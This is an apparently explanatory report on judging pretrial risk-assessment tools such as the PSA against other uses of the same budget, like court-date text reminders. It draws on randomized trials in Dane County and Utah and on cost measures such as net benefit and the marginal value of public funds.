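# Judging AI deployment against the non-AI interventions the same money could buy

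## What is being compared, and why use bail decisions as the test case?

A decision tool is software that turns facts about a person or case into a score or recommendation, which an official weighs in deciding what to do. Courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use such tools, some of which run on artificial intelligence (AI). Evaluators usually ask whether officials decide better with the tool than without it. An agency on a fixed budget also needs to know whether spending the same money on something else would do more good.

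Suppose a county has a fixed sum to spend on the people who pass through its courts and jail. It could buy a risk score that judges see when they decide whom to release before trial, text messages that remind defendants of their court dates, or reentry services, which help people leaving jail with work, housing or treatment. Each option might do some good. The opportunity cost of choosing one is the benefit the county would have gotten from the best of the others. This cost is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any invoice.

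Governments make choices of this kind in their ordinary budgets. The Judicial Council of California (2024) reported that the state's 2022 budget gave it $70 million in ongoing funding for court programs that support pretrial release. In *New data raises questions about San Francisco’s decision to replace $8M nonprofit*, Vân Neely (2026) reported that the city planned to replace an $8 million nonprofit pretrial service with its own $12.7 million program. New court data cast doubt on the nonprofit's record, but the city could still have spent the extra $4.7 million on something else.

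### Four comparators

A comparator is whatever an evaluator measures an intervention against, and an AI tool can be measured against four. The first is no tool, where the evaluator checks whether fewer people miss court or sit in jail with the tool than when the court carries on as before. The second is the unaided human, where the evaluator compares the tool's predictions with those that judges make on their own. The third is a simpler tool, such as a two-question checklist. The fourth is a non-AI use of the same money, such as court-date reminders or a caseworker's salary.

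Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of a county's 10,000 released defendants miss court in a year. The county spends $100,000 on a risk score for judges, and the number falls to 1,900. The score also predicts missed court dates better than the judges do. Of the 1,000 defendants it rates riskiest, 400 miss court, compared with 330 of the 1,000 the judges would have picked. A two-question checklist reduces the total only to 1,940. Many evaluations would stop there and recommend the score. But suppose that spending the $100,000 on reminders instead would have reduced the total to 1,700. The county then kept 100 people from missing court when the same money could have kept 300 from doing so. This comparison is easy only because both options cost the same and affect the same outcome. Otherwise, it needs a common scale, such as cost per missed court date avoided.

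Evaluation standards have become stricter, though mostly within a narrower range of alternatives. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues that a human-AI team should have to beat both the human alone and the model alone. In one of its analyses, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it in all six settings but never did better than the model alone, so the verdict depended entirely on the comparator. Auditors using the scoring guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) check whether a development team has grounds to expect its system to beat the status quo and simple non-AI alternatives on dimensions such as scale and speed. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) comes closer to opportunity cost, since its method counts against an AI system whatever its users missed by relying on AI instead of another process.

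These works generally compare AI with another way of doing the same task. A text reminder addresses the same outcome, missed court dates, without doing the judge's task, so an evaluator who lists only other ways of predicting risk will overlook it.

### From arrest to bench warrant

The pretrial stage runs from arrest to the end of the case. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes it in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. Police there either took the arrested person to the county jail or issued a citation with a summons to court. Some people charged with misdemeanors, the less serious crimes, could post a set sum and leave. The rest went before a judicial officer at a first hearing, which a local rule required within about 48 hours.

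At that hearing the defendant has not yet been convicted. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (R Street Institute, 2026) explains that the court therefore cannot punish the defendant, and that any restriction must serve a limited purpose, such as making sure the defendant returns to court or, where the facts support it, protecting the public. The officer has little time to work out what that requires. Hearings in Dane County typically lasted three to seven minutes, and each session covered 20 to 40 people. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, the officer chose between two kinds of bond. A signature bond let the defendant leave without paying, though the county could in principle claim a stated sum if the defendant later missed court. A cash bond required a deposit first, and defendants who could not find the money stayed in jail, which is called pretrial detention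 when it comes before a conviction.

The officer receives the risk score on a printed sheet at this hearing. The score can affect what follows only by changing the officer's decision or, as in Dane County, the level of supervision after release.

Defendants released before trial have to return for a series of court dates. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, put the typical rate of missed dates at 10 to 20 percent per date, with some courts reporting 50 percent. The legal term, failure to appear, covers absence for any reason, including forgetting. The Crime and Justice Institute surveyed people in jail on missed-court warrants in two counties, one in Kentucky and one in Utah. Of those who gave a single reason for a recent absence, 32 percent had not known about the date, 28 percent had no transportation and 19 percent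 forgot, according to *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, a digest by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organization that helps courts use pretrial scores. Reminders sent in the days before each court date can help people who would forget or don't know about it, but they do little for people without a ride.

When a defendant misses a court date, the judge can issue a bench warrant, which is an order to arrest the defendant. Police rarely look for the defendant, so the warrant stays open until an unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop, leads to an arrest. A judge then either releases the defendant again or sends the defendant to jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that in Santa Clara County, California, half of the public defender's clients who received bench warrants between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years of the missed date. They also note that arrests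 on open bench warrants make up 14 to 30 percent of jail bookings in many jurisdictions.

Jail may make people more likely to miss their next court date. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, whose 2025 study also appears in the APPR digest, compared people who spent more than a week in pretrial detention with people who spent a day or less. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that the odds of a missed court date or a new arrest were roughly 50 percent higher for those held more than a week. Judges did not assign detention at random, so part of the gap may reflect whom they chose to detain.

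Reentry services help people leaving jail or prison, whether after a few days on a warrant or after a full sentence. They mainly aim to reduce later arrests and improve work and housing, so they share only some outcomes with the score and the reminders. The three options can also run side by side. Dane County began offering text reminders in April 2017, shortly before it started giving its hearing officers a risk score. The options compete for money and can also interfere with each other. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that developers built many risk scores using data from court dates without reminders, so the scores may overstate the risk of people who now receive them.

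### The Public Safety Assessment

The score used in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The tool is free, but courts need criminal history data, software and trained staff to use it.

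Its inputs are nine facts that a clerk can find in existing records, so staff need not interview the defendant. They cover age, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, past convictions, past missed court dates and past sentences to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them. Each fact carries a fixed number of points, and different facts feed three separate outputs, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out:

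| Output | Form | Facts behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | Scale from 1 to 6 | Pending charge; any prior conviction; missed date in the past two years; older missed date |
| New criminal arrest | Scale from 1 to 6 | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions; missed date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration |
| New violent criminal arrest | Flag, present or absent | Violent current offense; the same at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction |

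A higher number means a higher estimated risk. The design matters for reminders because a defendant who merely forgets a court date and receives a warrant for it will have a higher score at the next arrest.

Each locality writes its own table matching PSA scores to conditions of release, and the PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. Dane County's version, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combined the scores with local policy to recommend a signature or cash bond, and the hearing officer was free to ignore the recommendation. The core requirements from APPR (2022) forbid staff to add the three scores together or, to avoid human error, to calculate them by hand.

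Sources disagree about whether these tools are AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the Dane County experiment, treats the PSA as its AI system. RTI International (2024), a research institute, stated that people, not machine learning or AI, had created the algorithms in the pretrial assessments then in use. In *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), the Safety and Justice Challenge expected AI-based instruments to become more common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the field in *Man and Machine* and concluded that most tools in use still rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's points seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of an outcome,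 with the results rounded to whole numbers.

So a trial of the PSA is weak evidence about how well a modern machine-learning model could predict, let alone a language model that reads police reports and case notes. Such a system might sort defendants better, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods at predicting crime, perhaps because a short list of facts about age and record contains few hidden patterns. The route from prediction to outcome carries over more safely, because any model's score has to change the judge's decision, and the decision has to change what happens to the defendant. The opportunity cost carries over too, because it depends on the budget.

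### Why bail suits the question

Courts record whether defendants appear, and police record arrests. These records give evaluators a clearer benchmark than most legal work offers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that nobody keeps a comparable record of whether a damages award was right. But researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, because those in jail can't miss court or commit a new offense outside. Arrest counts also depend on how heavily police patrol an area, so missed court dates are the cleaner measure.

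Many American counties already use pretrial risk assessment or court reminders. For *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues surveyed officials in 2019 and heard from 302 of the 428 counties in their sample. After weighting, about 48 percent had pretrial risk assessment and 33 percent had court reminders. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers counted a practice as present if even one official in the county reported it.

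The main reason to use bail decisions is that researchers have run randomized trials on both sides of the comparison. Because chance decides who gets the intervention in these trials, a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the intervention rather than to the kind of person who received it. In Dane County, chance determined which hearings came with a PSA printout from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Researchers have also tested reminders and reentry services in randomized trials, and the same few rules apply to interpreting all of them.

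Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara public defender to receive text reminders or not. At the first court date afterwards, judges issued bench warrants for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of clients with them. The difference is 2.5 percentage points (the percentages are rounded), or about 20 percent in relative terms. A budget officer needs the percentage-point figure because it gives the number of warrants avoided, which is 25 for every 1,000 people in the program.

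Chance also produces some difference between any two groups, and the confidence interval shows how much it might have affected the result. Here the 95 percent interval ran from 0.9 to 4.1 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In practice, the interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, so reminders might prevent as few as 9 warrants per 1,000 people or as many as 41. Because the whole range lies above zero, the result is statistically significant. The effect on jail is less certain. Without reminders, 6.6 percent of clients went to jail on a bench warrant, against 5.2 percent with them, and the interval for that difference runs from 0.2 to 2.6 points, which is from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

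An interval that includes zero can be misread as proof of no effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final summary of the Dane County trial, reported new criminal activity in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concluded that the score "simply had no effect." The results don't support so strong a conclusion. In a trial of 5,000 cases, split evenly, those percentages would give an interval from about 1.5 percentage points less new criminal activity with the score to 3.5 points more. A county could use such evidence to rule out a large benefit but not a small one, which may be worth having if the tool costs little.

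## How can a decision tool and a service be measured on one scale?

The county can compare a risk score with a reminder service by estimating how each changes outcomes relative to what would have happened without it. The service reaches the defendant directly while the score only informs the judge, but Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that putting a predictor into use is itself a policy change, which evaluators should study as they would any other program.

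### From accuracy to outcomes

A score can affect outcomes only through the official's decision, and Raji and colleagues divide that process into steps. The agency first sorts scores into categories such as high and low risk. An official sees the category and chooses an available action, which may or may not change what happens to the person. The agency also decides which cases get a score and whether officials must explain why they depart from it.

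For a tool meant to reduce missed court dates, these steps come down to a multiplication:

missed dates avoided = hearings × share of hearings where the score changes the decision × average fall in the chance of a missed date when it does

In a hypothetical county with 10,000 release hearings a year, the score differs from the judge's initial decision in 20 percent of them, and the judge follows the score in a quarter of those, so 500 decisions change. If each change cuts the chance of a missed court date by 20 percentage points, the tool prevents 100 missed dates a year. The score's accuracy affects this total only if it makes judges more willing to follow the score or makes the changed decisions better.

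A prediction is enough to decide whether to act when the action's effect is already known. Raji and colleagues give the example of an umbrella, which is certain to keep off rain, so a forecast settles whether to carry one. Bail conditions work less reliably, so a prediction alone doesn't settle whether to impose them.

Each step between a prediction and a better outcome can fail. Epic, a hospital software company, reported good accuracy for its model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers received a tool for matching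 jobseekers to programs and largely ignored it. In Wisconsin's public schools, an observational study of a system that flagged likely dropouts suggested weak or no effects on students. At Georgia State University, a protocol that used data to direct student advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial, but the trial measured the advising and the data together, so it can't show how much the prediction added.

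The way researchers run a trial may also affect how officials respond. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, suggest that judges follow a score less when they see it in only some cases, when it flags more people than they can deal with, or when they watch it make mistakes. In Dane County the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases, so the trial might understate the effect of providing it at every hearing. Raji and Liu built this behavior into a model and simulated it with the Dane County data, which is a reason for some caution about the trial's estimate but doesn't show that the judge there behaved this way.

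### Three measures

Suppose the tool in the invented county costs $400,000 a year and prevents those 100 missed dates. A service costing $50 a person, offered to 2,000 people, cuts the share who miss court by 5 percentage points, so it also prevents 100 missed dates, for $100,000. Suppose too that preventing a missed date is worth $1,500 to the people affected, mainly defendants who stay out of jail, and saves the government $600 in police and jail costs.

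| Measure | Formula | Tool | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per outcome avoided | Extra cost ÷ bad outcomes prevented | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Net benefit | Benefits to people + government savings − cost | −$190,000 | $110,000 |
| Marginal value of public funds (MVPF) | Benefits to people ÷ (cost − government savings) | 0.44 | 3.75 |

All three favor the service. They can disagree in other cases, because each leaves something out.

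Cost per outcome avoided is the easiest measure to calculate and the hardest to manipulate because it does not require a price for a missed court date. It also gives the opportunity cost directly. If the service worked equally well for 8,000 people, the tool's $400,000 would have prevented 400 missed dates instead of 100. But the measure counts only one outcome. If the tool also kept people out of jail, the $4,000 figure would include the tool's whole cost but leave out that benefit. The county also cannot tell from this measure alone whether preventing a missed date is worth $1,000.

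Net benefit combines different outcomes by putting them all in dollars, so its accuracy depends on the prices assigned to them. Economists often also count the cost of raising the money. Taxes change how much people work, so a dollar of revenue costs society more than a dollar. García and Heckman (2022), in *Three Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs*, consider net benefit the right test of a policy and fault the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) for omitting this cost.

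MVPF measures the benefit to recipients per net dollar the government spends. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser used it to compare 133 US policies in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020). In *The Case for Using the MVPF in Empirical Welfare Analysis* (2022), they answer the complaint about taxes by pointing out that a tax has its own MVPF. By their estimate, a 1993 tax increase cost top earners $1.85 for every dollar it raised, while an expansion of tax credits for low-paid workers in the same law delivered $1.12 per dollar. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much more a dollar matters to a low-paid worker than to a top earner, and MVPF keeps that judgment explicit. Like any ratio, though, it doesn't show how large a policy is.

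### When both options pay for themselves

If the government's saving per missed date were $1,000 instead of $600, the service's savings would equal its $100,000 cost, and its net cost would be zero. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser define the MVPF of any policy with positive benefits and no net cost as infinite, and it stays infinite as savings grow further. Decision algorithms can also have an infinite MVPF. Liu and colleagues note that Ludwig and colleagues have argued this, partly on the grounds that one place can reuse a model that another has built.

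An infinite MVPF is a good result, but it can't rank two proposals that both have one. Suppose a county has $100,000 and two proposals that would each use all of it. A score would return $150,000 to the government and give people $100,000 in benefits. A service would return $120,000 and give people $300,000. Both have an infinite MVPF, but the net benefit is $150,000 for the score and $320,000 for the service, so the county should buy the service.

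Hendren and Sprung-Keyser answer this sort of example with a policy that costs $100, returns $99 to the government and gives people $100. Its net benefit is small, but the government could run it 75 times for a net cost of $75 and deliver $7,500 in benefits. They object that the case for net benefit assumes a fixed limit on upfront spending, when the government should care about net cost.

Their reply works for a scholarship with more applicants waiting, but not for a risk score, because a county can't install the same score 75 times for the same hearings. The reply also requires $7,500 upfront, which an agency with a fixed appropriation may not have. García and Heckman add that the savings don't necessarily go to the agency that paid for the program. For example, a court that buys a tool may reduce the sheriff's costs instead of its own.

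A county with a fixed sum to spend should choose the affordable combination of options with the highest total net benefit. Ranking options individually by net benefit can lead to the wrong choice when their costs differ. For example, two $50,000 services with net benefits of $200,000 each produce $400,000 in total, more than one $100,000 service with a net benefit of $320,000. García and Heckman would also treat the same program at two sizes as two separate options, since doubling a program's spending may not double its results.

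### The next dollar and the average dollar

A county deciding where to put its next $100,000 needs to know what that money would add, which can differ a good deal from what past spending achieved on average. Suppose $380,000 of the tool's cost is fixed, covering things like software and a data link, and the rest is $2 per hearing. The service has only its $50 per person. If the tool always prevents one missed date per 100 hearings, its cost per missed date avoided depends heavily on the size of the county:

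| Hearings per year | Tool | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $19,200 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 47,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | $580 | $1,000 |

A big city and a rural county could look at the same trial results and correctly make opposite choices. So could two counties of the same size if only one already owns the tool. For that county, extending the tool to another 1,000 hearings costs $2,000 and prevents 10 missed dates, or $200 each, which beats the service. When the contract comes up for renewal, the county can avoid the $380,000 fixed cost by not renewing, so that cost goes back into the calculation.

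Additional spending on the service can also achieve less per dollar than the average so far. Staff may start with people who are likely to miss court and move on to people who would have come anyway. If the effect falls from 5 percentage points to 2 for the next group, each missed date avoided costs $2,500.

The same distinction matters for savings, where mistakes can be large. Vera Institute of Justice's *A Guide to Calculating Justice-System Marginal Costs* (2013) warns that analysts who use average costs usually overstate what a policy change will save, because averages include overhead that the change doesn't affect. For jails in Washington State in 2009, Vera gives an average cost of $28,900 per inmate per year. The short-run marginal cost, which is what a jail saves soon after it holds one fewer person, was $3,457, and the long-run marginal cost was $21,469. Most of the gap between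 the two marginal costs is staff. Vera's *Data and Methods* explains that spending on officers stays constant until the jail population falls far enough to close a housing unit, which Vera took to be 100 beds.

The choice of jail cost can decide whether a program seems to pay for itself. If each missed date avoided by the $100,000 service also avoids 15 days in jail, the county saves about $119,000 at the average cost, and the MVPF is infinite. The same service saves about $88,000 at the long-run marginal cost, for an MVPF of about 13, and about $14,000 at the short-run cost, for an MVPF under 2. An infinite MVPF in a published evaluation is therefore a reason to check which jail cost the evaluator used.

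### Costs that evaluations omit

Liu and colleagues define total cost of ownership as everything an organization spends on developing, buying and maintaining a decision tool. They want organizations to ask whether a tool is worth that cost, given the other program changes the money could pay for. The license is often a small part of the cost. The Montana Judicial Branch's *Pre-Trial Funding Summary for 27B* lists $25,000 for assessment software in fiscal year 2026 and $225,174 for 2.5 staff positions, two of them for coordinating the PSA. Another $615,000 goes to five counties as grants, which may pay for pretrial work other than scoring. The software is about 3 percent of the $873,098 total.

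Ferrere's *Estimating the Costs of Implementing Pretrial Assessment and Monitoring Services* lists what counties should budget for, including records, software, training, data analysts and a study to validate the tool on local cases. Some tools also require interviews, which need a secure room in the jail and someone to check the answers. The PSA doesn't use interviews, but *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, still divides the local work into seven phases, from agreeing on a list of violent offenses to training everyone who will use the score.

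A decision tool keeps costing money after its launch because staff have to check its accuracy and retrain it when accuracy falls. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a routine check found that an algorithm for predicting which cancer patients would die had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. A pretrial score can also become less accurate if police practice or the mix of defendants changes.

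A decision tool can take up staff time that isn't included in its price. If a judge spends one minute reading the score at each of 10,000 hearings a year, that adds up to about 167 hours. The county pays the judge the same salary either way, but in a five-minute hearing, that minute leaves the lawyers with less time.

Health researchers have found that published evaluations of AI often skip these items. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covered 19 studies and concluded that their reported savings may be too high because they often left out indirect and infrastructure costs. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, a review of 48 evaluations, found that AI saved money or was cost-effective in 89 percent of the main analyses, but also found signs of systematic optimism. *Assessing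 the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* found that researchers rarely compared their modeled results with what happened after implementation.

Services have hidden costs too, such as the staff time needed to collect working phone numbers, so a fair comparison applies the same checklist to the tool and the service.

### Liberty, crime and other things without a price

Missed court dates are fairly easy to count and compare. Jail and crime are harder, because a judge who detains more people may prevent some crime but also jail people who would have committed none. Combining the two into a single total requires deciding how much jail time is worth imposing to prevent a given amount of crime.

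One way to get a rate is to ask people. *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal, reports a survey that asked people about the harms of jail and crime as if they might experience either one themselves. It concludes that the harm crime does rarely justifies jailing someone to prevent it. Answers to these hypothetical questions are shaky evidence, since many respondents will have no experience of jail. Even a reliable average wouldn't settle how far a court may go in trading an unconvicted person's liberty for other people's safety.

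An evaluator can sometimes avoid choosing a rate by calculating the rate at which the ranking would change. In the first example, the service's net benefit was $300,000 higher than the tool's. Suppose the tool also led judges to release people they would otherwise have held, sparing 6,000 more days in jail than the service did. The tool would then rank higher if a day of freedom were worth more than $50. Few people would spend a day in jail for $50, so the county could settle the ranking without agreeing on an exact value, but it would have to debate the value if the threshold were $500.

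Health care has dealt with a similar problem for decades through health technology assessment, the formal review of whether a treatment is worth its cost. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for the National Health Service. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One QALY is a year in full health. Patients describe their mobility, pain and other aspects of their health in a short questionnaire, and NICE converts the answers into a number using the general public's judgments of how bad each state of health would be. This lets analysts compare a cancer drug with a hip operation. They divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, and NICE compares the result with a threshold.

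In principle the threshold represents opportunity cost. Money for a new drug comes out of other care, so the drug improves health overall only if it produces a QALY more cheaply than the care it displaces. NICE's range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for many years, until the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that the NHS produces an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is right, a drug approved at £30,000 per QALY displaces about 2.3 QALYs for each one it provides. They attribute the increase to pressure from the US government and drug companies. NICE says the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on medicines, and expects the change to bring patients three to five more new medicines or uses a year.

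Courts have no common measure like the QALY, and a cost threshold for missed court dates would work only for comparing options that aim to prevent them. But a county can use the same method without a national figure. It can compare a tool with its best unfunded option, which in the invented county prevents a missed date for $1,000. If the tool costs $4,000 for the same result, the county can turn it down unless the tool's other benefits make up the difference.

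## What happens when judges are given a pretrial risk score?

Researchers have run randomized trials of the PSA in Wisconsin and Utah, and have studied several other places where courts adopted a risk score. Judges' decisions usually moved somewhat toward the recommendations. There is much less evidence that defendants behaved differently afterwards.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County's hearing officers, called commissioners, received the PSA printout in a randomly chosen half of cases, as did the prosecutor and defense lawyer. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab followed each case for two years.

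The printout changed some decisions. Danser and colleagues illustrate the shift with defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal arrest:

| Decision at the first hearing | Score available | Score not available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no payment) | 45% | 58% | −13 points |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% | +11 points |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% | +2 points |

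The first two differences are statistically significant. By contrast, in Greiner and colleagues' interim report on the first year's data, commissioners with the printout were less likely to require cash from defendants with low scores, or asked for less of it. The bail these commissioners set also varied less in type and amount from case to case, and this effect was stronger than the shift toward the recommendations. A county might value that consistency for its own sake, provided the cases that now get the same bail really are alike.

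None of the outcomes the county hoped to improve changed detectably. Rates of new criminal activity were nearly identical with and without the score, and there was no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Two things may explain the jail result. Most of the extra cash bail at score 5 was for $500 or less, which some defendants can pay, and harsher decisions for high scorers would have offset milder ones for low scorers.

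The county's published summary of the trial gives no confidence intervals, but the rough calculation in the first section showed that a trial of about this size could miss a benefit of a point or so.

At the time, Dane County also shortened the wait for a first hearing, tested defendants for drugs less often, issued more citations in place of arrests and expanded its text reminders. These changes affected both groups, so they don't bias the comparison between them, though they would bias a comparison of the county before and after 2017. But they may have reduced the score's effect. If a text reminder was enough to get a forgetful defendant to court, warning the commissioner about that defendant couldn't help much.

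### Why outcomes stayed the same

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

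Those values are better than chance but still leave many errors. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom will miss court, and has enough staff to supervise 200 people. If it chose them at random, it would supervise about 40 of those who will miss court. With an AUC of 0.64 it would supervise about 65, and with 0.73 about 85, assuming that the scores of people who miss court and people who attend follow bell curves of equal width. Even with the better score, more than half of the people it supervised would have come to court anyway.

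Some local results fall below the usual range. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* reports an AUC in Pierce County of 0.61 for new arrests and 0.66 for violent arrests. The AUC was lowest for missed court dates, the most common of the three problems, which involved about a third of released defendants there.

The score may have been a better predictor than the flat pattern in Dane County makes it look. Commissioners set cash bail more often for high scorers, and defendants who spend weeks in jail have fewer days on which to miss court or be arrested. That would narrow the gap in rates between high and low scorers even if the score ranked people well. The text reminders could also have narrowed the gap in missed court dates.

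The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. The researchers estimated that about 5 percent of people would miss court or be arrested if released on a signature bond but would not if the commissioner required cash. The other 95 percent would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If that estimate is roughly right, about 50 defendants in 1,000 hearings in that courtroom would respond to bail. Even a score that identified all of them could prevent trouble in at most 50 cases, and in fewer if commissioners were already requiring cash from some of them. An analysis of the interim data found that commissioners agreed with the actual score's recommendation in 56 more cases per 1,000 when they saw it. If 5 percent of those defendants responded to bail, the score would have changed the conduct of about three people. Some of the 56 changes were toward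 leniency, so the net number of problems prevented would be even lower, too low for a trial of this size to detect.

The same research group has since worked out what a more useful score would have to predict. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would get into trouble either way, those whom cash bail would keep out of trouble, and those who would get into trouble because of it, perhaps after losing a job during a few weeks in jail. A risk score estimates only what a defendant will do if released without conditions, so it gives the same number to a person whom bail would deter and a person whom it wouldn't. The paper sets out how to weigh these cases against each other, but it doesn't build a working score.

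### Judge alone, judge with the score, score alone

A score might help judges make fewer mistakes even if the total number of arrests barely changes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* tests this on 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, counting two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new offense. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new offense if released on a signature bond.

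False positives don't appear in any record, because nobody knows what a defendant who got cash bail would have done without it. The trial's randomization still lets researchers measure how the score changes the share of false positives. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the group with the score has 2 percentage points more people who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, it must have 2 points fewer false positives, meaning people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond but received cash bail.

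Commissioners made mistakes at about the same rate with the score as without it. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The researchers looked for kinds of cases in which the score helped and found only those with fairly high failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores and a violence flag. Showing the score only in those cases would reduce the overall error rate by about one percentage point.

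The trial had no group in which the score alone made the decision, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Following the score's recommendation every time would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did, with no clear reduction in false negatives (releasing someone who is arrested again). The commissioners were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

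Two features of this test limit what we can learn from it about prediction. The recommendations came from Dane County's table, which converted PSA scores into bail recommendations and was stricter than the commissioners. A county with the same PSA and a more lenient table would have gotten different results. The test also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. Because only 5 percent of people responded to bail, many of those "correct" decisions would not have prevented an arrest.

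The researchers also tried a language model in place of the PSA. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the same nine facts about each defendant and asked it to choose cash bail or release. It was also harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail. Part of its poor performance may reflect the level of risk at which it chose bail, since the team asked for a decision rather than a probability. Much stronger models are now available, but even a better model would be limited by what bail can do.

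### The Utah trial

The second trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. A score might have more influence there than in Dane County, because Utah judges made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing where the defendant or the lawyers could speak. The judges had the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

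Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When the PSA's recommendation was release without payment, judges required cash bail in about 80 percent of cases without the score and about 72 percent with it. Based on counts from Imai and colleagues, the share of all defendants released without cash bail was 18.3 percent without the score and 23.6 percent with it, a difference of 5.3 points (95 percent interval about 3.7 to 6.9).

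The paper lists new-arrest rates for each combination of decision and recommendation but doesn't combine them into an overall effect. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives about 16.3 percent arrested again within two years without the score and 17.1 percent with it. The interval for the difference runs from a decrease of about 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 2.3. This is a rough calculation without the adjustments the researchers would make, but a large reduction in crime looks unlikely and a small increase is possible.

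The PSA pushed decisions in opposite directions in the two places. In Dane County, the local recommendations were stricter than the commissioners, and high scorers got more cash bail. In Utah, the recommendations were more lenient than the judges, and more people avoided cash bail. A county can't use the PSA's accuracy to predict which effect the tool will have. It has to compare its proposed recommendations with what its judges already do.

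In Utah, then, the score mainly helped people who no longer had to find money for bail, so its value depends on how much that matters. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the score grew stronger as they put more weight on cash bail. Their figures don't show how much jail time the score saved, though. A defendant who needs no cash can still stay in jail on another charge or an immigration hold, and one who must pay may do so the same day.

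### Courts that adopted a score without a trial

Most courts introduce a score for everyone at once, so researchers have to look for a comparison group afterwards. Kentucky made risk assessment a required part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges there changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits.

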